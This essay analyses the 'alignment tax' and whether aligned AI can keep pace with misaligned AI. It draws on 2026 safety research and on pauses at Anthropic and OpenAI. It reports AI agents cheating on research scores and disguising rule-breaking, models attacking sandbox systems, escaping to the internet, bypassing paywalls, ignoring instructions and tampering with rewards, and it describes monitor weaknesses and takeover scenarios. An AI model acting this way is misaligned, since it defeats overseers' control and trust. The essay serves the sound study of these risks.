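Cotton-Barratt argues that the first AIs to match people at research and planning would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build a power base. To become a leading AI lab, they would need a great deal of computing power and a large organisation, which they could hardly keep secret. They might instead hide inside an existing lab and steer its work, but he expects labs to look for this. That expectation seems weaker since the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI was slow to recognise.

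He expects that by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers, many of them AIs, will have worked out most of the general theory of supervising smarter systems. People should also have a better idea of which technical paths are dangerous, so they would find it easier to agree to a high alignment tax if one were still needed.

The middle period is dangerous because progress could be uneven across fields. Until AI is superintelligent, people automate each field at human speed, and no field gets very far ahead. A strong superintelligence could probably automate every field, and the pace in each would depend on how much computing power people gave that field. In between, AI might do one kind of research at a superhuman level and still be poor at another. If capabilities research pulled ahead of safety research, the tax would jump. Cotton-Barratt notes that safety research could pull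 ahead instead, but a substantial chance of the bad case is enough to make the period risky.

This period may not be far off, and the peak will be more sudden if capabilities rise faster. In *AI #193* (2026), an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

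Cotton-Barratt was not very confident in this picture and offered it partly to start a discussion. The tax would later fall only if safe designs with a low tax exist, AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and what researchers learn about one generation of AI applies to the next.

### Whether cheap safe designs exist

Cotton-Barratt asks whether there is any conceivable way to structure a mind so that its thinking is useful, aligned and safe, and answers "Surely yes". The first such minds might need a lot of oversight. As researchers learned to recognise safe thinking and understand what triggers unsafe thinking, they could build minds that mostly thought safely and needed little oversight.

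For the long-run alignment tax to be low, a safe mind must be possible, which is easy to believe. It must also be almost as fast and cheap as the best unsafe one. If it needed twice the computing power to do the same work, the tax would stay near 100% however well researchers understood the mind. People would also have to be able to tell that it was safe, or they would keep paying for oversight it didn't need. The argument covers only technical safety, so the cost of working out what people want would remain.

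### Why capabilities research may be easier to automate

Capabilities researchers can check their work by testing a model on a benchmark, changing the training and testing again. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that alignment researchers can't do the equivalent, because they can't safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the AI they care about.

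Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. An AI trained on human ratings learns to produce research that reviewers approve of, so its remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers tend to miss. AI also makes mistakes that people don't expect, and produces more research than they can check carefully. These problems can arise even if the AI, unlike Agent-4, doesn't want to sabotage the work.

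Even correct research can mislead people who combine it badly. Suppose they start with a 25% probability that a new AI is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.03%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one, it falls only to about 14%. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here people might deploy a misaligned AI before they found it.

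A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people worked on alignment. The commenter reasoned that AI companies can measure progress in capabilities by their revenue, and later perhaps by the world's output of chips and electricity, and can try again after a failed attempt.

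Cotton-Barratt accepts that good metrics may give capabilities research an early advantage, which is one reason he expects the tax to peak. He suspects the advantage will disappear, because an AI that understands safety deeply enough could use its own judgement as the metric or design simple tests that track real safety. But people would need some way to know that the AI's judgement was sound, which is the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. Their argument fits his expectation of a peak, but casts doubt on how soon the tax would fall afterwards.

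Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks much alignment research is like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He would automate that part first and use the results to help automate conceptual research, which people have little way to evaluate except by thinking about it.

Cotton-Barratt's later essay *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) makes a similar division. AI will probably automate alignment experiments at about the same time as capabilities research, because both need the same skills. Conceptual work, which includes deciding what to measure, will probably be automated later because it has no reliable signal of progress. The third kind is the engineering work of making a particular system more aligned, such as auditing its training data or supervising it as it trains. If AI could do the conceptual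 work well, he thinks alignment would be more or less solved. Until then, the other two kinds of work would serve to prevent catastrophe.

OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Its figures show uneven progress. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. A Russian news report on the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a 29% success rate for building environments to train and test models, which safety researchers also need.

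According to the same report, OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind two recent models, while researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some of theirs with agents. This difference is consistent with safety research lagging, but it may have little to do with safety, because researchers working on post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour and skills, also credited people with every main idea. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* mentions a second-hand finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

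### Experiments with automated safety researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic test of how much safety research AI can do by itself. Nine AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

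In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, invented facts and sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer to agree with the user. For each failure, they picked a small open model with plenty of room for improvement. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for training methods that would fix the failure.

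Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then saw how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score its method had closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The agents could not train the model to imitate a stronger one, and a monitor read their code for rule-breaking. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The researchers held out one more benchmark as a test.

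The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also outperformed the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. In conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

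The comparison favours the agents, though, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic reports that Claude's method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

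The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a published technique that trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a single trial, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than the others, but both groups had read the same literature. The experiment therefore suggests that AI can refine known safety methods cheaply, but it provides less evidence about whether AI can find new ones.

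The improvements probably made the models worse at following instructions. In the version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. But a fall in all ten cases is hard to explain by chance, so the agents may have lowered one part of the alignment tax, the cost of research, while leaving some loss of performance.

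Thirty-minute experiments also make research unusually fast. The 150 attempts for one failure take each of the five agents about 15 hours of training. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when an AI works on a task for days. If each attempt took five days, the same search would take 150 days. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Some failures may also be so new or rare that nobody has written a test for them, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise.

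Even a good test can miss serious problems. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance, but some tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might do much more damage.

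### Whether solutions carry over to new kinds of AI

Cheap safety research permanently lowers the alignment tax only if its results still apply to the next model. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on. That is encouraging, but a new kind of AI would be a much bigger change than a larger model.

They also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. This is the closest the experiments come to one generation aligning the next, but the two models were nearly equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on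 an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 also worked to improve its score on the same audit used for the final comparison, so the result may overstate its success.

The agents' ideas transferred less well to other subjects and to a working product. Wen and colleagues took two of the ideas for judging chat answers and tried them on mathematics and coding. One worked on both, and the other failed on coding. They then tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they did not apply the idea well, but they also conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they start from.

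Cotton-Barratt grants that a new kind of AI could make existing safety practices obsolete, though he expects some general lessons about how to do safety work to carry over. If little carried over, each new kind of AI would bring another peak in the alignment tax. In the growth model, three peaks that each lowered growth by 0.4 for five years would cancel almost all the advantage people get from 99-to-1 odds and the five-year handicap. In the 2026 essay he still considers this danger unresolved, and asks whether each generation's alignment techniques will transfer to the next or developers' luck will run out.

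### Whether AI will be good enough at philosophy

Cotton-Barratt thinks safety research may need a kind of philosophical competence to recognise which directions are safer. He thinks capabilities research is less likely to need this competence, and he expected AI to have it "in some sense" by the time it approached strong superintelligence.

Will Aldred, replying to the 2024 post, was doubtful. He gave a 30 to 40% chance that, if developers build a superintelligence that tries to do what they want, it would be good enough at philosophy without special effort from them to avoid causing an existential catastrophe through philosophical mistakes. He based this mainly on Wei Dai's writings. He also pointed to OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, which did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-response writing. Developers can train a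 model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, but philosophers seldom agree on which answers are correct. The o1 evidence is now two years old, but the training difficulty remains.

Cotton-Barratt replied by distinguishing two levels of philosophical competence. Strong competence covers every philosophical question, including those about the nature of morality that no observation could settle. Weak competence is the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet test. He did not claim that AI would develop the strong version.

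He expects weak competence because it is useful for many tasks and developers can train for it. They could test an AI on simplified problems whose answers they already know, and keep the training methods that work best. He also thinks weak competence is enough for research on keeping AI aligned, because it is ultimately a factual question whether a new AI would do something well-informed people would consider terrible.

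Aldred noticed that high-energy physics and the science of consciousness also fit this definition, and that an AI could be superhuman at both and still misjudge what people would consider terrible. Cotton-Barratt agreed that training in one field might not produce the general skill. But if an AI did well in several such fields without training on them, he would expect it to be good at the rest.

Their disagreement is partly about whether skill on problems with known answers carries over to problems without them. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this on finished research that an AI has not seen, but warn that people can't measure the carry-over directly when they can't judge the final answer. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if developers keep AIs roughly aligned until weak competence arrives, later alignment failures account for only a small part of the total risk. Aldred worried that an AI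 might try to do what people want before it had this competence, and that things could then go badly very quickly.

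## What safety measures cost AI developers today

Safety measures already weaken AI companies' models, use chips and engineers' time, and cause delays. Most of these are currently level costs, but some would become growth costs if developers had to incur them again for every new model, or if AI came to do most of the work of building more AI.

### Lost performance

An early study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), tested simple ways of making a language model helpful, honest and harmless, such as writing instructions into its prompt. The benefits grew with model size, and large models lost no performance. But prompting leaves the network unchanged, whereas most later methods retrain it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive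 study of the performance lost through retraining. They found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, may lose more from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with model responses. They tried two sets of responses. SafeChain responses contain long chains of reasoning, while DirectRefusal responses, which the team put together themselves, contain a short stock thought and then a flat refusal.

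The researchers tested the resulting models on competition mathematics (AIME24), doctoral-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked the models 1,000 other harmful questions and had a separate model judge how many of the answers were harmful.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
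| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much better at hard problems but also much more willing to give harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training, probably because the model had learned to think briefly about everything. Safety training with SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by only about seven points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. The ten-point fall on AIME24 means nine correct answers instead of twelve, because the test has only 30 problems.

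One of two other reasoning models, a DeepSeek model, lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain training, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect the GPQA loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning, so the training text resembled what the model would have written anyway. The other model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer. Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had reported that it could improve some reasoning scores as well as safety, but Huang and colleagues did not find this.

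Later methods try to avoid the loss by changing the training data or protecting parts of the network. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing, has it write out its own safety reasoning, and then trains it on that reasoning. The smallest Qwen3 model became safer this way than with a common form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), reasoned about as well, and took much less time to train. It has 0.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as s1.1-32B. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, a method of safety training that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability, although DirectRefusal, with the shortest reasoning of all, did the most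 damage.

The newest of these methods, *SAVeR²* (2026), first trains a model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its developers say this makes the model safer without reducing its general ability. They define the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance from the original model, or zero if performance stays the same or improves. Under this definition, if one model loses four points after safety training and another gains four, the average tax is two points, though the average change is zero. The 2025 survey found that earlier fixes had left a slight loss. The newer claims come from the methods' developers, so it is too early to say that the loss has gone.

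In all these experiments, "safety" means refusing harmful questions. Huang and colleagues, for example, asked a reasoning model for a Spanish swear word. The model found the word after a long search. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong. A model that refuses such questions could still have goals its developers didn't intend. The experiments therefore measure the side effects of one kind of training, and those of giving an AI the right goals could be quite different.

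Alignment can also make a model more useful. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra update because, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done, both of which matter to customers. Similarly, in February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was trying to earn a reward for honesty by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers, neither of which would help a user.

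OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as both more capable at cybersecurity and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models on the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and still solved some tasks legitimately. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how capable Astra would have been with less alignment training.

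Safeguards around a model can make it less useful even if they don't change the model. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, it also offered the model's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. Much of this is meant to stop people from misusing the model. A misaligned AI that controlled its own computers could use all its abilities without needing anyone's permission.

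Safety training currently lowers a model's accuracy without slowing growth, because each new model is trained separately and doesn't inherit the last one's losses. If lost accuracy meant an equal proportional loss of resources, which is a rough guess, SafeChain would lower the aligned side's odds from 99 to 1 to about 88 to 1, and DirectRefusal would lower them to about 51 to 1. People would keep at least 98% of all resources in either case. Once AI did most of the work of producing more AI, the same loss would slow growth, because a weaker model would take longer to build its successor.

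### Computing power and staff

Safety training can be cheap. Huang and colleagues' training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. Monitoring a deployed model costs much more, because the cost rises with use.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to larger systems, which examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work, though the overhead varies a lot. At 20%, about 17 of every 100 machines do the monitoring, compared with 20 of 100 for the aligned side in the earlier example of two equally matched sides.

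This is a level cost while people do most of the work of building data centres and power stations. In a fully automated economy it could slow growth, by an amount that depends on computers' share of the economy. If computers were the whole economy, spending a sixth of output on monitoring would lower growth from 0.8 a year, the rate in the earlier example, to about 0.63, and the two sides would reach parity after about 32 doublings of the misaligned AI's resources. But based on the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots and computers 20% more expensive would lower growth by only 1 or 2%, and parity would take hundreds of doublings.

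The overhead might fall. OpenAI says it wants future models to be so well aligned that they never set off the safeguards. The larger monitoring systems would then rarely be needed, but the detectors would still have to run at every step to confirm that the models weren't setting off the safeguards.

Safety measures also take staff away from other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April 2026. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The reassignments came before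 the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

If each of those engineers cost $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, three months of their time would come to about $12 million. The company probably lost more from the features they didn't build. Both are level costs, since the engineers went back to their previous work. But in November Anthropic began moving more than 100 other employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. If such moves come before every new generation of models, they are closer to a permanent expense.

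Some of this work is not really an alignment tax, because Anthropic wanted to protect its systems and its customers' data from skilled attackers as well as from its own models. A misaligned AI with its own chips would also need to protect them from thieves, which would require some of the same work.

The need for human review could slow growth more than chips do. By spring 2026, Anthropic was making training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from, faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and a person had to judge each one that software flagged. If safety depends on human reviewers, a company must either slow to their pace or let some bad environments through. Anthropic did both to some extent, as it stopped making changes for about a month and later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. OpenAI expects its models to do most security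 work soon, which would remove part of this limit but require people to trust those models.

### Pauses and a shelved release

The two companies' most visible safety costs in 2026 were delays:

| Company | What it stopped | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April | Anthropic rebuilt its review process and fixed the environments before using them again |
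| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Smaller-scale work resumed first, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | After the July disclosures | Internal and external tests were running again by 31 August |
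| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments had not |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
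| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | The delay was at least six weeks |

During Anthropic's April freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included broken tasks and rewards for cheating. The company told Axios that it paused some training environments later in the year to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

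OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November it called training without live internet access the responsible approach for now.

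In October, Anthropic similarly restricted live internet access across its internal tests until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. It also moved some public tests offline or dropped them. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes Claude models exploiting software flaws on real websites or getting around paywalls. One model submitted an online form despite instructions not to. Nobody has measured how much losing internet access reduces what a model learns or what its developers learn about it.

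A single delay sets the aligned side back once without slowing its later growth. Suppose everyone's resources double every year, and the aligned side starts with 99 times the resources of a misaligned AI. If the whole aligned side stopped growing for six weeks while the misaligned AI carried on, its advantage would fall to about 91 to 1. If the aligned side instead needed an extra six weeks for every model, and a model would otherwise take six months, its growth rate would fall by almost a fifth, and the misaligned AI would catch up after about 35 years.

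There are signs that some of these delays will recur. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the latest delay. The company had raised the safety standard it had to meet before training its next generation of models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new requirements, including stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, "slow the pace of model releases". But a company that has rebuilt its sandboxes doesn't have to start again for the next model. Staff can also work on other things during a pause, so a two-week pause may delay a release by less than two weeks.

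The shelved release shows that a pause can delay a model without making it less capable. Customers waited nearly two months for GPT-6.2 Astra, but by OpenAI's account it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

### What rivals do to the price of safety

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will require as its models become more capable. It had committed to stop training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the new version withdrew this commitment, and that Anthropic explained the change by describing what would happen if one developer paused for safety alone. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers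 didn't make similar ones, although the old version was easy to read as a binding promise.

Anthropic's reasoning is based on competition between companies. If two developers both pause for a month, neither gains on the other, but if only one pauses, it loses a month's progress relative to the other and may lose customers and researchers. The same safety measure sets a company back much more when its rivals don't adopt it, which is one reason both companies have said that the industry should slow down together.

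Anthropic has nevertheless paused several times since the change, so competition may affect how long a company pauses more than whether it pauses. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. In six weeks, a company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead, and a company one month ahead would fall behind. A longer lead therefore lets a company spend more time on safety without falling behind, however dangerous its model is.

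Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued after the August pause that a slowdown should last long enough to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that neither company was certain to take that long, and that market pressure would be one of the deciding factors. That pressure was strong in November, when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading.

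### The missing comparison with a misaligned rival

The measurements compare a model with an earlier version of itself, or a company with its own plans or its competitors. The strategy-stealing argument is about an aligned AI competing against a misaligned AI with similar resources, and none of the measurements make that comparison.

Anthropic deliberately made something like a misaligned model by training a version of Claude on 80 real practice tasks that its staff or software had found to reward cheating. In simulations, this version tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before that training behaved much better, as did several public models. Anthropic compared how badly the models behaved, but not how much useful work each could do or how quickly each could have gained resources.

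Even a precise figure for what companies lose to safety measures might not show how much those measures disadvantage aligned AI against misaligned AI. A misaligned AI hidden inside OpenAI would have stopped training along with everything else in September, and monitoring would also have taken computing power from it. Aligned AI would bear the full disadvantage only against a misaligned AI that had its own computers, and that AI would have its own burdens, such as keeping its successors loyal.

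Companies may also be spending less than safety requires. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether a 20% overhead is enough to catch an AI that is trying to hide.

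## Costs of serving human values that research may not remove

Serving human values could still put aligned AI at a disadvantage even if monitoring became free and safety training stopped making models worse at mathematics. People need food and safety, take time to decide what they want, want to enjoy some of what they own, and object to certain ways of getting more. In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates the disadvantages of having to point an AI at a goal from those that come from the goal itself. For example, a rule against lying could hold an AI back even if developers could instil it at no cost.

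Carlsmith also separates human labour from human values. He expects machines to beat people at almost every job in the long run, but that alone wouldn't defeat human values. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, the guard does the work and the parent's wishes direct it. AI systems could likewise do work directed by people's wishes. The question is then whether those wishes would make the work slower or more expensive than a misaligned AI's goals would. Several of the eleven failures on Christiano's list are ways this might happen.

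### Keeping people safe

An aligned AI may need its users alive for more than their own sake, because "do what this person wants" is a simple instruction only while the person is there to ask. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips doesn't need people alive, so it could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano points out that the advantage could also go the other way, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure that may be just as easy to attack.

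Feeding and housing a population of a given size is a level cost, because it takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. So is building shelters. Protection becomes a growth cost if it has to keep pace with the attacker. If guarding people took 5% of the aligned side's output however large its economy became, that 5% would never be available for growth.

In an emergency, AI systems might store people in some frozen state and revive them later. Christiano considers this workable, though most people would be very unhappy about it, and he thinks it almost certainly won't be necessary.

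A threat can also work without anyone carrying it out. Christiano imagines a minority with 1% of the world's resources that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it has far more to lose. Giving in would cut its odds from 99:1 to 1:1 in a single step, a level cost that does as much damage as 92 years of the 5-point growth tax in the earlier example. Christiano had no strong view about how likely such threats were to succeed.

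### Keeping people's judgement their own

A rival can defeat an AI that does whatever Paul wants by changing what Paul wants. Paul could defend himself by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings. Christiano thinks people would find this much harder to accept than physical isolation, because it would cut them off from one another. The loss would mostly be in happiness, since AI systems could keep running the factories while their owners stayed isolated.

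If people chose to stay in contact with the misaligned AI, persuasion could slow the aligned side's growth by steadily draining its resources, as repeated failures to align new systems would. If the misaligned AI won over the owners of 2% of the aligned side's resources each year, the two sides would have equal resources after about 34 years.

Some values may also be easier to spread than others, no matter who spreads them. Christiano gives the example of a world where it is easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to pursue something subtler. He thinks this matters more than the danger to any one person's judgement, because it could happen before AI is powerful. He accepts that later generations may reach different values through good arguments, and might be right to, but he would not accept a change that came from a computer searching through every possible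 argument for one that persuaded people.

Simple goals also make it easier to cooperate. Two AIs whose goals fit on a page could write down a compromise and pool everything they own. People who don't yet know what they want can't do that, but Christiano suggests they could hold a lottery. If 99 people each own one unit of resources, each could accept a 1-in-99 chance of controlling all 99. Everyone's expected influence stays the same, and the winner can act as single-mindedly as an AI. People could also divide the proceeds of a joint project equally, or let members vote against particular uses. He thinks these methods are good enough that coordination won't be a big problem.

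### Refusing ruthless and reckless methods

An agent willing to cheat has every option an honest agent has, and some others. Christiano thinks strong scruples about how to gain resources would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority agreed to crush anyone who lacked them. Refusing a single dishonest deal is a level cost, but a rule that makes every deal slightly less profitable is a growth cost.

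Carlsmith has a similar worry about politics. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, but that is a short test of a few systems. Some other system might be more competitive but involve exploitation or tyranny. People would then have to choose between falling behind and adopting a system they hate.

Reckless agents have a different advantage because they accept risks that would stop a more careful agent. Suppose a new technology has a 1% chance of destroying everything and otherwise multiplies its user's resources by ten. A misaligned AI with 1% of all resources would raise its expected share to about 9% by using the technology. If people refused to use it, their expected share would fall from 99% to about 90%. If they copied the AI, their expected share would be about 97%, but the chance of extinction would rise from 1% to about 2%. People who cared only about their expected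 share should copy the AI, but anyone who regards extinction as much worse than losing part of the future might reasonably refuse.

Christiano doesn't think recklessness matters much, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. He adds that this depends on which technologies exist and he could easily be wrong. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that some people might want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

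### Spending on the present

Christiano's last item is that people care about many things besides long-run influence. His example is the 9.9-to-1 case from the growth model, in which people put only a tenth of their resources towards the long run and the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence.

Whether the loss comes only once, as he suggested, depends on how people spend. In the earlier example of an automated economy, a side that reinvests everything grows at 0.8 a year. People could put a tenth of their machines into a fund that reinvests everything, and live on what the other nine tenths produce after repairs. The fund would grow as fast as the misaligned AI, and the AI's share would settle at about 9%. But people's spending would stay fixed while the economy grew. If they spent a constant share of their output, so that living standards rose with the economy, their side would grow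 more slowly than the AI every year.

| How people spend | AI's share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reinvest everything | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| They reinvest the output of a tenth of their machines and live on the rest | 8.0% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| They spend a tenth of their output every year | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60.0% |
| They spend four fifths of their output every year | 35.5% | 96.8% | over 99.9% |

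If people consume a tenth of output, the aligned side loses most of the future within fifty years, though for the first decade this looks like the way to live well that gives up the least. The last row uses roughly the share that people consume today. That leaves just enough output to replace the fifth of the machines that wears out each year, so the aligned side wouldn't grow, and the AI would overtake it in under six years.

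Economists have studied the same effect among households. Mitra and Sorger (2013) confirmed a conjecture by Frank Ramsey using a model in which households differ in patience and can't borrow. After some finite time, the most patient household owns all the capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a growing population in which newcomers arrive with no wealth. But in some versions of that economy, less patient people keep some capital too.

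AI could make patience matter more. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality rise indefinitely. Patel's summary is that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors in AI would control all the galaxies. The essay is about human investors, but a misaligned AI that never spends anything on itself would be more patient than any human investor.

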